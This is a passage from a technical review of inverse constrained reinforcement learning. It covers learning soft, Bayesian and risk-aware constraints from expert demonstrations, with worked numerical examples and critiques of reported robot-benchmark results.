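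Removing components one at a time on the goal task showed that the penalty for unfamiliar states matters most for safety. Without it, the cost rose from 34 to 45. Removing the upper limit lowered the average cost to 29 but made the cost vary much more between seeds. The limit may therefore make training more consistent, but there is no sign that it makes the average policy safer.

More demonstrations generally made the results worse. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's driving style changed between recording sessions, which would have paired similar states with conflicting actions.

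### Choosing an approach

For a single task in an unchanged environment, a learned penalty is a sensible first choice. It has fewer parts to tune, and the tests on robots give no sign that it performs worse than a multiplier method. The leaky ReLU and the L2 penalty are worth including from the start. Separate critics and resets can be left out unless training is unstable, in which case both should be added at the same time.

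If the cost will be used with a new reward, it needs a budget and a multiplier in the new task. It can still come from inverse reinforcement learning, provided that someone first checks that the cost is close to zero for permitted behaviour, including behaviour that only the new task requires. Reusing the old penalty at its old size is risky even after a small increase in reward. When there are several tasks to learn from, Kim and colleagues' version with one multiplier per task fits better.

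A limit on average cost is another reason to keep the multiplier, because a fixed penalty gives the agent no incentive to choose the right mixture, as in the earlier example of two roads.

SafeQIL suits cases where only a policy is needed and staying close to the demonstrations matters more than reward. It still violates constraints, so it is unsuitable where even one violation would be unacceptable. PCSE is useful when simulator steps take a lot of time or compute and an expert can answer questions during training.

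## Learning a cost that is bounded only on average

The 2021 algorithm assumes that the expert never violates the constraint, but even a careful expert sometimes does when the environment is noisy. If a delivery robot has to drive past 20 cells of flower bed, with a 1% chance of slipping into the bed at each one, it will enter the bed on about 18% of trips. In the maximum entropy model, a trajectory with a forbidden step has zero probability, so one recorded slip is enough to rule out the true constraint. With a constraint network, one slip doesn't rule it out, but each recorded slip still raises the flower bed's feasibility score. Sensor noise causes the same problem, and the survey by Liu and colleagues recommends soft constraints for both kinds of noise.

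A soft constraint with a budget of 0.2 entries per trip fits this robot, because 20 chances of 1% add up to an average of 0.2 entries. Other limits are defined as averages, such as a rule to use no more than 3 units of energy per trip on average. The 2022 paper *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, by Gaurav and colleagues, uses this example to introduce a method for learning such limits in continuous spaces.

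A bound on average cost is the wrong model where a single violation is unacceptable. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by turning the remaining budget and time into a cost limit for each action as the policy runs.

### Two alternating problems

The method keeps a set $\Pi$ of all the policies it has found so far. In the policy step, it looks for the best policy within the budget,

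$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \varepsilon,$$

and adds $\pi^*$ to $\Pi$. In the constraint step, it changes the cost function:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\; J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_E) \le \varepsilon .$$

The inner minimum is the lowest cost of any policy in $\Pi$. If the constraint step can raise this minimum above the budget, it rules out every policy in $\Pi$, and the next policy step must find a new one. The expert stays within the budget throughout. The process ends when the policy step returns a policy that the constraint step cannot rule out without also ruling out the expert.

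### Fixing the budget in advance

Both the cost and the budget are unknown, but the method learns only the cost. It can fix the budget at any positive value because multiplying the cost and the budget by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are allowed. For example, a cost of 2 per unit of energy with a budget of 6 allows the same policies as a cost of 1 with a budget of 3.

Gaurav and colleagues note that this holds only if the learned cost can take any value. Their own network ends in a sigmoid, so the cost of a step cannot exceed 1. The network can therefore rule out a single visit to a forbidden cell when the budget is 0.99, but when the budget is 5.99 it can rule out a shortcut only by assigning high costs to at least six of its steps. When they raised the budget on two grid worlds from 0.99 to 2.99 and then 5.99, the learned constraints did mark more cells as costly.

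Someone therefore has to choose the budget. The experiments used 0.99 for the grid worlds and budgets between 5 and 50 for the carts and simulated robots, chosen after trying two values per task. In these tests, the expert's trajectories satisfied the same budget under the true cost, so the learned cost started out on the right scale. Recordings of human drivers do not come with a budget. The single-task method of Kim and colleagues avoids the choice by using the expert's own cost as the budget.

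### The convergence theorem

If both steps find exact solutions, the last policy added to $\Pi$ produces the same trajectories as the expert. The theorem's main assumption is that no other policy earns the same expected reward as the expert. The proof also requires that rewards are never negative, which can be ensured by adding a constant if all episodes are equally long. Finally, it requires a finite number of policies. Gaurav and colleagues argue that the number is finite because computers store a policy's parameters with limited precision.

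The proof works by contradiction. With finitely many policies, the alternation must at some point stop producing new ones. The policy step then returns a policy that is already in $\Pi$ and fits the budget, so the latest constraint step failed to push every policy in $\Pi$ over it. Now suppose that none of these policies matches the expert. The expert always fits the budget, so the policy step could have chosen the expert's policy each time. It found something else, which must have earned more. Consider the cost

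$$\hat c(s,a) = \frac{\varepsilon\, r(s,a)}{J_r(\pi_E)} .$$

Under this cost, the expert's total is exactly $\varepsilon$, and every policy in $\Pi$ costs more than $\varepsilon$ because it earns more than the expert. The constraint step could therefore have pushed all of them over the budget, which contradicts its failure to do so. (The argument also needs a starting cost that the expert can afford, such as zero everywhere. Otherwise the first policy might earn less than the expert.)

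The cost in the proof only caps reward. It makes the expert's behaviour optimal but contains no information about flower beds or energy. The theorem therefore guarantees that the method reproduces the expert's behaviour, but not that it finds the true constraint.

The uniqueness assumption can hold only if the learner chooses from a restricted set of policies. If one policy earns more than the expert and another earns less, choosing between them at random with the right probabilities earns exactly as much as the expert, so the assumption fails when the learner can choose from all random policies.

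### What the practical version gives up

The max-min problem in the constraint step is hard to solve, so the practical algorithm maximises the average cost of a mixture of the old policies, $J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}})$, with the same limit on the expert's cost. This average can be high even when one of the old policies stays within the budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and there are two old policies. One cost function assigns them costs of 0 and 10, for an average of 5, and another assigns 2 to each, for an average of 2. Maximising the average selects the first cost function, although it leaves one policy within the budget and the second rules out both.

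With this change, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to converge, although Gaurav and colleagues report that it still did in their experiments. They also replace the expert's policy with 50 recorded trajectories, and the limit on the expert's cost with a fixed penalty. They train a new policy from scratch in each round, using ten rounds for the small tasks and five for the robots.

### Reweighting with a normalising flow

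As training progresses, newer policies in the mixture follow more of the expert's route. Raising the mixture's cost then also raises the expert's cost, and the penalty has to reverse that increase. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to trajectories that resemble the expert's.

To measure how closely a step resembles the expert's, the algorithm uses a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into the distribution of the data. Each stage is reversible, so the network can compute the probability density at any point. After training on the expert's states and actions, the flow gives a high density to steps like the expert's. The algorithm counts a step as unlike the expert's if its negative log-density is more than one standard deviation above the expert's average.

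The weight $w(\tau)$ of a trajectory is the share of its steps that are unlike the expert's. The algorithm uses these weights twice. It samples each old policy in proportion to the average weight of that policy's trajectories, and then weights the sampled trajectories again:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \frac{\sum_\tau w(\tau)\,c(\tau)}{\sum_\tau w(\tau)},$$

where $c(\tau)$ is the discounted cost of the trajectory. Because of the division, only the relative sizes of the weights matter. If every trajectory in the mixture resembled the expert's to the same degree, the weights would cancel out and protect nothing. The protection depends on older policies that behave differently from the expert staying in the mixture.

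### A constraint update in numbers

Suppose every trajectory has three steps and there are three kinds of cell: start, lawn and path. The expert goes from the start along the path for two steps. The sampled policies produce one trajectory with two lawn steps, one with a lawn step followed by a path step, and one identical to the expert's. If the flow classifies the start and the path as expert-like, their weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0 respectively.

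The budget is 1, there is no discounting, and every cell starts with a cost of 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, the updates change these costs directly instead of changing a network's weights. Writing $c_S$, $c_L$ and $c_P$ for the costs of start, lawn and path, the mixture's cost is $c_S + \tfrac{5}{3}c_L + \tfrac{1}{3}c_P$ and the expert's is $c_S + 2c_P$. The update minimises

$$-\Big(c_S + \tfrac{5}{3}c_L + \tfrac{1}{3}c_P\Big) + 15\,\max\big(0,\; c_S + 2c_P - 1\big),$$

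where 15 is the penalty weight from the experiments. The expert's cost is 1.2 at first, so the penalty is active. The gradient is then 14 for the start, −1.67 for the lawn and 29.67 for the path. A step of size 0.01 subtracts 1% of each from the costs.

| | Start | Lawn | Path | Expert's route | Two lawn steps | One lawn step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
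| After 1 update | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| After 9 updates | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 1.02 |

One update brings the expert within the budget, while the route with two lawn steps still exceeds it. The penalty then switches off and all costs rise slowly, the lawn's five times as fast as the path's. After nine updates, both lawn routes exceed the budget. With equal weights, the lawn and path costs would rise at the same rate, and the expert's cost would reach 0.72 instead of 0.60.

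The start cell also gets a cost, although it is harmless and every route passes through it. The objective has no term that favours small costs, so further updates would keep raising costs until the expert used up the budget. If costs cannot exceed 1, the exact solution in this example gives the start and the lawn a cost of 1 and the path a cost of 0. This is another reason a larger budget can lead to more costly cells.

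### Results on grid worlds and carts

Gaurav and colleagues tested the method on two 7-by-7 grid worlds and the two cart-and-pole tasks described earlier, with five seeds each. CartPole Move Right has a simple position limit, while the rule in CartPole Mid also depends on the action. The comparison includes the 2021 algorithm and an adversarial method similar to GACL. The table gives the constraint error and the distance from the expert's visits, both explained earlier. Lower is better for both.

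| Task | Error: soft | Error: 2021 | Error: adversarial | Distance: soft | Distance: 2021 | Distance: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world A | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 1.73 | 1.76 |
| Grid world B | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.15 | 1.29 |
| CartPole Move Right | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1.63 | 12.32 | 1.80 |
| CartPole Mid | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 3.04 | 13.21 | 7.23 |

The soft-constraint method had the lowest constraint error on every task. On CartPole Mid, a network that forbade nothing would have an error of about 0.31, so the other two methods had learned very little there. The soft-constraint method's advantage in behaviour is less clear, because on Grid world B and CartPole Move Right the adversarial method's policies were about as close to the expert's as its own.

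The cart tasks may exaggerate the 2021 algorithm's weakness. The cart can start in the forbidden region, so some violations are unavoidable, yet the 2021 algorithm ran with a budget of zero while the new method had budgets of 50 and 30. The results illustrate what happens when a hard constraint is the wrong model, but they provide little evidence about how the two methods compare on tasks where it is appropriate.

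Reweighting did little beyond speeding up learning, and Gaurav and colleagues call the improvement minor. They did not test the weights on policies and on trajectories separately, so it is unclear whether both are necessary. Anyone implementing the method could reasonably start with a mixture of equally weighted policies and add the flow only if learning is slow.

They also made Grid world A slippery, so the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. The constraint error fell from 0.08 without slips to 0.02 with a 10% chance of slipping, and returned to 0.08 with a 50% chance. They suggest that a few slips help because the agent sees more of the grid, while many slips make the demonstrations too noisy. The test did not include a hard-constraint method for comparison, so it does not show how much of the tolerance for noise comes from the soft constraint.

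### Limits of the method

The method learns one cost function for a known reward. If an expert has separate limits on energy and noise, a single cost that adds the two can still explain the expert's behaviour in one task. But under a new reward, an agent constrained only by that sum could use far too much energy and compensate by being very quiet. *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025), later work by the same researcher, still focuses on learning a single constraint, though one of any complexity.

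Gaurav and colleagues expect that if the expert is suboptimal, the method will find a different constraint under which the demonstrations would be optimal. Kim and colleagues' guarantee holds even for suboptimal experts, because it only compares the learned policy with the expert's.

Training a complete new policy in each round takes many simulator steps. The method still ran faster than the 2021 algorithm on six of eight tasks, including one of the two built from highway recordings. On Grid world A it took 1 hour 16 minutes, compared with 10 hours 43 minutes for the 2021 algorithm, but on the half-cheetah it took 9 hours 32 minutes, compared with 7 hours 28 minutes. The policy-training code differed, so these times do not isolate the effect of the method. The extra steps will matter more if each simulator step is slow.

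An average is also hard to estimate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing the expected cost exactly would require infinitely many trajectories. If an expert has a high-cost accident on 1% of trips, there is a 60% chance that 50 recorded trips include no such accident.

### Later work on average-cost constraints

Later methods often use the average-cost game of Kim and colleagues to learn other kinds of constraint, as *ILCL* does for rules about the order of events.

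Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn an average-cost constraint from human judgements instead of demonstrations. People compare pairs of trajectories and label each trajectory safe or unsafe. The learned cost $\hat C(\tau)$ should be at most 0 for safe trajectories and positive for unsafe ones. The budget is fixed at 0, but the constraint is still soft because safe trajectories can have negative costs that offset the positive costs of unsafe ones.

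Their main concern is that a model can label every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose that 95 trajectories cost 1 each, five cost 60 each, and the true budget is 3. The average is 3.95, so the policy is unsafe. A model that assigns the five bad trajectories a cost of 5 still ranks and labels every trajectory correctly, but its average is 1.2, so the policy appears safe. Such extreme costs are common in practice because one accident often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to hit something else.

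The usual training loss for an unsafe trajectory is $-\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Li and colleagues replace it with $-\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau)-\delta)$, which pushes the learned cost of unsafe trajectories above a margin $\delta$ instead of above zero. They prove that, after the same number of training steps, this loss gives every unsafe trajectory a higher learned cost than the usual loss does, and they report better safety and reward than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. However, $\delta$ has to be chosen using other information, because the labels do not record how bad an unsafe trajectory was. The average learned cost remains too low if $\delta$ is too small, and the policy becomes overcautious if it is too large.

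## Keeping a probability distribution over constraints

Most of the methods described so far return a single cost function. When there are only a few demonstrations, many constraints fit them about equally well, as with the half-cheetah that only runs forward, and a single cost function doesn't show the alternatives. Bayesian methods instead infer a probability distribution over the candidate constraints. Its spread represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more demonstrations are added.

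### Three possible walls

Let $C$ be a candidate constraint and $\mathcal{D}$ the demonstrations. Bayes' rule is

$$p(C \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid C)\,p(C)}{\sum_{C'} p(\mathcal{D} \mid C')\,p(C')} .$$

The prior $p(C)$ is the probability of the constraint $C$ before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid C)$ is the probability of the data $\mathcal{D}$ under that constraint, which can be computed with the maximum entropy model, for example. Multiplying the two and normalizing gives the posterior $p(C \mid \mathcal{D})$, the probability of the constraint given the data.

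Suppose a robot can stop 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres behind its starting point. The reward grows with distance so that, in the maximum entropy model, each stop has twice the weight of the one before (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16). A wall limits the robot to 2, 3 or 4 metres, and each limit is equally likely at first. The probability of a stop at 2 metres is 4/7 under the first limit, 4/15 under the second and 4/31 under the third.

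| Demonstrations | Limit of 2 m | Limit of 3 m | Limit of 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One stop at 2 m | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| Three stops at 2 m | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Three stops at 2 m, one at 3 m | 0% | 95% | 5% |

After one demonstration, the most probable limit is 2 metres, but it has a 41% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the robot would only lose some reward. A prior that favours small constraints can lead to the opposite error, where the chosen limit is too loose. With priors of 10%, 10% and 80% on limits of 2, 3 and 4 metres, one stop at 2 metres gives posteriors of 31%, 14% and 55%. A method that keeps only the most probable limit would send the robot to 4 metres, where it has a 45% chance of breaking the true constraint. The full posterior shows that stopping at 3 metres reduces this risk to 31%, and that stopping at 2 metres removes it.

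### Sampling whole constraints

Listing every candidate soon becomes impossible. A 9-by-9 grid has $2^{81}$ possible sets of forbidden cells, or about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) therefore sample from the posterior, using a method called Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL).

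As the survey by Liu and colleagues explains, each sample is a complete map of forbidden states together with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the penalty. The sampler is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which works as follows:

1. Make a small change to the current map or to $\lambda$.
2. Compute the values of all states and actions under the changed constraint.
3. Use these values to calculate the probability of each action the expert took, and multiply the probabilities to get the likelihood.
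4. Accept the change if it raises the prior times the likelihood. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.

After many repetitions, each constraint's share of the samples approximates its posterior probability. Since the likelihood is a product over steps, it can also score fragments of trajectories and isolated state-action pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues consider this ability one of the method's main advantages, and they report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods produced.

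The samples yield either the most probable map, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, or an average map. In the example with equal priors and one stop at 2 metres, the MAP estimate is the 2-metre limit. The average map gives the 3-metre stop a 59% chance of being forbidden and the 4-metre stop an 87% chance.

The survey describes BICRL as using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This updating is correct if each run uses new demonstrations, but the method becomes overconfident if runs reuse the same ones. For example, counting a single stop at 2 metres three times would raise the probability of the first limit from 59% to 90%.

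Step 2 takes the most computation, because every proposed constraint needs new values, even if the sampler then rejects it. In a small grid, dynamic programming can compute these values exactly. On a robot, computing them would mean training a policy for each proposal. At one hour per policy, 1,000 proposals would take about six weeks.

Bayesian methods for inferring rewards have the same problem, as *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. In grid-world tests in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a standard sampler took 0.86 seconds per effectively independent sample with 9 states and 246 seconds with 144 states. At the slower rate, 1,000 samples take 68 hours. The paper's own sampler, which draws the values first and derives the rewards from them, took 0.77 seconds per sample on the largest grid. A constraint penalty is an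 unknown part of the reward, so a similar shortcut might work for constraints.

Papadimitriou and colleagues reduce the computation with a hierarchical version, which infers constraints in separate parts of the space and then combines them. Treated separately, nine 3-by-3 blocks have only 4,608 possible maps in total. But according to the survey, they tested BICRL mainly on discrete problems, and extending it to continuous spaces is an open problem.

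### Rankings in place of new policies

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, avoid step 2 by using a different likelihood. A person sorts recorded trajectories into groups from best to worst. If trajectory $i$ is in a better group than trajectory $j$, the model gives this ranking the probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar r_i - m}}{e^{\beta \bar r_i - m} + e^{\beta \bar r_j}},$$

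where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step, including any penalties under the candidate constraint, and $m$ is a margin.

Suppose a safe trajectory earns 2 per step and an unsafe one earns 3. With $\beta = 1$, no margin and no constraint, the correct ranking has a probability of 27%. If we add a wall with a penalty of 50 per step and the unsafe trajectory spends 10% of its steps beyond it, that trajectory's average falls to $-2$ and the probability of the correct ranking rises to 98%. The calculation needs only the recorded trajectories, not a new policy.

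A margin of 2 would lower the 98% to 88%, so the candidate would need a heavier penalty to score as well. Margins let the method learn that some violations are worse than others. The person describes the relative gaps between groups, such as one being four times another, and the margins are tuned until the learned rewards match those ratios.

Papadimitriou and Brown also sampled the position of a single wall, which was at 8 for the half-cheetah and 10 for the ant. Given 100 good and 100 bad trajectories per robot, their method had mean squared errors in position of 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. The soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues had errors of 69.7 and 103.4, which means it put the wall close to the start. Papadimitriou and Brown's method took just under an hour per robot, and the older soft-constraint method took about six hours.

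The comparison favours the new method, because its labelled bad trajectories show what lies beyond the wall. The older method received 200 good trajectories, some of which contained violations. Still, the result shows that posterior sampling can work on simulated robots when the constraint has a simple, known form and someone can supply bad examples.

However, the method returns only the MAP estimate, and the spread of its samples may be too narrow to measure uncertainty. Comparing 100 good trajectories with 100 bad ones gives 10,000 rankings, which the likelihood treats as independent evidence even though they come from only 200 trajectories.

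### A Beta distribution at every state and action

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It chooses a family of simple distributions and adjusts their parameters to approximate the posterior. Variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), which Liu and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, uses the Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. Write $x$ for a state-action pair. A network $f$ outputs two numbers for each $x$, and a smooth function makes them positive:

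$$\phi(x) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(a,b), \qquad [a,b] = \log\big(1+e^{f(x)}\big).$$

The mean feasibility score is $a/(a+b)$, and a larger sum $a+b$ makes the distribution narrower. For example, Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03.

Let $q$ be the distribution that the network describes and $p(\phi)$ the prior. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\phi)\big),$$

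a quantity called the evidence lower bound. The first term is the maximum entropy likelihood of the 2021 algorithm, averaged over scores drawn from $q$. The second is the KL divergence from the prior, here a distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(a_0,b_0)$. Liu and colleagues approximate it by adding up the divergence at every state-action pair in the data, each of which is

$$\log\frac{B(a_0,b_0)}{B(a,b)} + (a-a_0)\big[\psi(a)-\psi(a+b)\big] + (b-b_0)\big[\psi(b)-\psi(a+b)\big].$$

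$B$ is the beta function, which scales the distribution so that its total probability is 1, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

A point keeps the prior's mean as its score if the expert and the policy visit it equally often. A mean near 1 therefore favours small constraints, as Anwar and colleagues' regulariser does. The sum $a_0+b_0$ controls how hard the scores are to change.

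A simplified case shows the size of both effects. Suppose that the network can set $a$ and $b$ freely at each point, that the policy's data stay fixed, and that the KL sum covers both data sets. If the expert visits a point $n_E$ times and the policy visits it $n_\pi$ times, the best distribution is

$$\mathrm{Beta}(a_0+k,\; b_0), \qquad k = \frac{n_E-n_\pi}{n_E+n_\pi}.$$

With a Beta(1.8, 0.2) prior, the mean score is 0.93 where only the expert goes and 0.80 where only the policy goes. With Beta(18, 2), which has the same mean of 0.9, both scores stay within 0.01 of that mean. An implementation can give the data more influence by multiplying the KL term by a small weight $w$, which replaces $k$ with $k/w$.

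In the formula, $k$ depends on the ratio of visits and not on their number, so ten times as many demonstrations of the same kind leave the distribution just as wide. Under Bayes' rule, repeated demonstrations would narrow it, as they did in the example with three walls. VICRL differs because its objective counts the prior once per data point instead of once in total. A narrow distribution from VICRL therefore doesn't imply plenty of evidence. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the two parameters of the network in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* do grow with the number of demonstrations.

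### How the samples reach the policy

In the forward step, VICRL draws a score $\phi$ for each state and action and uses $1-\phi$ as the policy's cost. Liu and colleagues attribute the method's good results to a conservative policy that must satisfy all the sampled constraints. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* says instead that earlier methods, including VICRL, use the distribution only to compute an expected feasibility.

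The mathematics supports the second description. The policy problem limits the average cost, and the average of $1-\phi$ is $b/(a+b)$, regardless of the distribution's width. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both give an average cost of 0.1 per step. The same is true of the trajectory cost based on a product of scores, because the average of a product of independent draws is the product of their averages. Only a budget of zero, which is unattainable, would require a policy to satisfy every sample. The width would make the policy more cautious only if the forward step used something other than the average, such as a low quantile of $\phi$.

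### Scores on the five robot tasks

Each entry in the table gives the violation rate followed by the feasible reward, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 0% / 3,480 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
| Blocked Ant | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| Biased Pendulum | 100% / 0.85 | 58% / 5.73 | 73% / 1.02 | 39% / 6.64 |
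| Blocked Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 141 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |

VICRL earned the most reward on three tasks and had a lower violation rate than MECL on every task except the ant, so it is a reasonable default among the four baselines. Its largest gain over MECL was on the half-cheetah. But GACL, which learns single scores rather than a distribution, also had no violations there and earned nearly as much reward, so avoiding violations on this task does not require a distribution. VICRL also uses a different regulariser from MECL, which may explain some of the improvement.

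On the swimmer, VICRL violated the constraint in 59% of episodes and GACL in 42%, and GACL earned three times as much reward. Both violation rates had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so their ranges overlap. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report the difference as significant, with a p-value of about 0.0001. For each of the five seeds, they compare episodes from the two trained policies, then average the p-values. This test can show that two trained policies differ, but not that one method would do better in new training runs.

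The distribution did not give VICRL an advantage when the expert was unreliable either. When Liu and colleagues added violations to 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories, MECL was the most robust of the four methods, although it too did much worse at 80%.

### Whether separate distributions describe a whole constraint

A posterior over constraint functions must include how the scores at different points depend on each other, which a separate Beta distribution at each point leaves out. In the three-wall example, after one stop at 2 metres, the chance that stops at 3 and 4 metres are both allowed is 13%. Treating the stops as independent, with the same individual probabilities, reduces this to 5%. It also gives an 8% chance that 3 metres is forbidden and 4 metres is allowed, which no wall in the example could produce.

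The error grows with the length of a trajectory. Suppose a robot spends 100 steps in a region that is either entirely allowed or entirely forbidden, with equal probability, so the true cost is either 0 or 100 violations. With VICRL, the estimated cost is a sum of independent draws from Beta(0.5, 0.5), one for each step. This sum has the right average, 50, but it almost always falls between 40 and 60, even though neither possible cost is in that range. The network's shared weights give neighbouring points similar values of $a$ and $b$, but the draws are still independent.

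BICRL avoids this problem because each of its samples is a complete map. For continuous spaces, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at different points are correlated. Its algorithm samples several complete constraint functions that fit the demonstrations, then chooses start and goal states for new demonstrations that should reduce the remaining uncertainty. The demonstrations must be locally optimal, meaning no small change would improve them.

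### Testing calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the actions that a method gives an 80% probability of being allowed should actually be allowed. The benchmark's scores measure VICRL's policies, and the errors Papadimitriou and Brown report measure a single best estimate, so neither tests calibration. Liu and colleagues also plot samples of the learned cost against the robot's position, which allows a visual comparison with the true wall but does not check the probabilities.

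VICRL's distribution is difficult to test when the constraint is a hard wall. The distribution is over $\phi$, the extent to which an action is allowed, and the true value is exactly 0 behind the wall and 1 elsewhere. The central 90% of Beta(9, 1), for example, runs from 0.72 to 0.99 and contains neither value. A test would instead have to treat the mean as the probability that the action is allowed.

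The test is simple in a simulator. A researcher would place walls at 100 random positions, train an expert for each, run the inference, and compare the inferred probabilities with the true walls. Liu and colleagues report two to four hours of computing per run on the robot tasks, so 100 runs of one method would take 200 to 400 hours, plus the time to train the experts.

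## Chance constraints, risk measures and confidence levels

A robot that must stop before a wall can hit it for two reasons. The floor may be slippery, so the same braking command doesn't always stop the robot in time, or the learner may have inferred the wrong position for the wall because it had few demonstrations. The slippery floor causes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world. More demonstrations can reduce epistemic uncertainty, such as doubt about the wall's position, but not aleatoric uncertainty.

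A claim such as "90% safe" can refer to confidence in the inferred constraint or to the probability of satisfying it. Suppose the data imply a 90% probability that a wall is at least 2 metres away, and a robot's brakes stop it within 2 metres 95% of the time. If these two events are independent, the robot is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%.

### Three limits on the same costs

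Let $C$ be the total cost of a trajectory. A chance constraint allows at most a share $\delta$ of trajectories to exceed the budget:

$$\Pr(C \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of trajectories. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average. An equivalent formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \Big\{ t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C-t)\big] \Big\}.$$

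Suppose three equally likely episodes cost 1, 2 and 6, and the budget is 3.

| Measure | Value | Does the policy pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 3 | Yes |
| Probability of exceeding the budget | 1/3 | Only if $\delta$ is at least 1/3 |
| CVaR of the worst third | 6 | No |

If the worst episode had a cost of 60 instead of 6, the probability of exceeding the budget would still be 1/3, but the CVaR would rise to 60. A chance constraint therefore does not penalize a policy for how far its episodes exceed the budget. A CVaR limit does, and it also implies a chance constraint. If the average cost of the worst 5% of trajectories is within the budget, at most 5% of trajectories can exceed it.

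*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of a known quantity, such as a robot's velocity, by training the variable $t$ alongside the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. In ICRL the cost is unknown, so a method has to estimate the tail of a cost it is still learning.

### Uncertainty-aware ICRL

UAICRL, the method in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024), addresses uncertainty from both random dynamics and missing data. It keeps the usual alternation between policy training and constraint updates, but changes the training to handle the first and the updates to handle the second.

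For random dynamics, UAICRL limits the CVaR of the policy's cost instead of the average cost. Its critic predicts 64 quantiles of the future cost to describe the distribution, because CVaR can't be computed from the average alone, which is all an ordinary cost critic predicts. Suppose one action always costs 1, and another costs 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. Both cost 1 on average, but the CVaR over the worst quarter of outcomes is 1 for the steady action and 4 for the risky one. UAICRL uses CVaR to compute the cost advantages in PPO-Lagrange, so the policy favours the steady action.

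For missing data, the method measures how much several versions of the constraint network disagree. It creates the versions with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If version $m$ gives a trajectory the feasibility score $\phi_m$, the disagreement among $M$ versions is

$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \phi_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(\phi_m),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. If two versions give scores of 0.9 and 0.1, $I$ is 0.37. If both give 0.5, $I$ is zero, because they agree that the outcome is uncertain.

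To reduce this disagreement, UAICRL adds artificial trajectories to the training data. A flow network generates these trajectories. It assigns a flow to each action in each state, and training makes the flow into every state match the flow out of it, except at the final states of recorded trajectories, which absorb flow. The network then picks actions with probability proportional to their flow and runs them in the simulator, producing new trajectories that resemble the recorded ones.

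The complete method works as follows:

1. Train a flow network on the expert's trajectories.
2. Train the policy under the current constraint, using CVaR.
3. Run the policy and train another flow network on its trajectories.
4. Generate trajectories from both networks, and add them to the expert's data and the policy's data respectively.
5. Update the constraint network on the enlarged data, with a bonus for scores that stay uncertain on generated trajectories.
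6. Return to step 2 until the policy's trajectories match the expert's.

Step 4 labels a generated trajectory as feasible because it resembles the expert's, without checking it against the true constraint. A generated shortcut through a forbidden area would therefore train the network to classify that area as allowed. In one grid world, however, the generated routes removed false constraints that the 2021 algorithm had learned.

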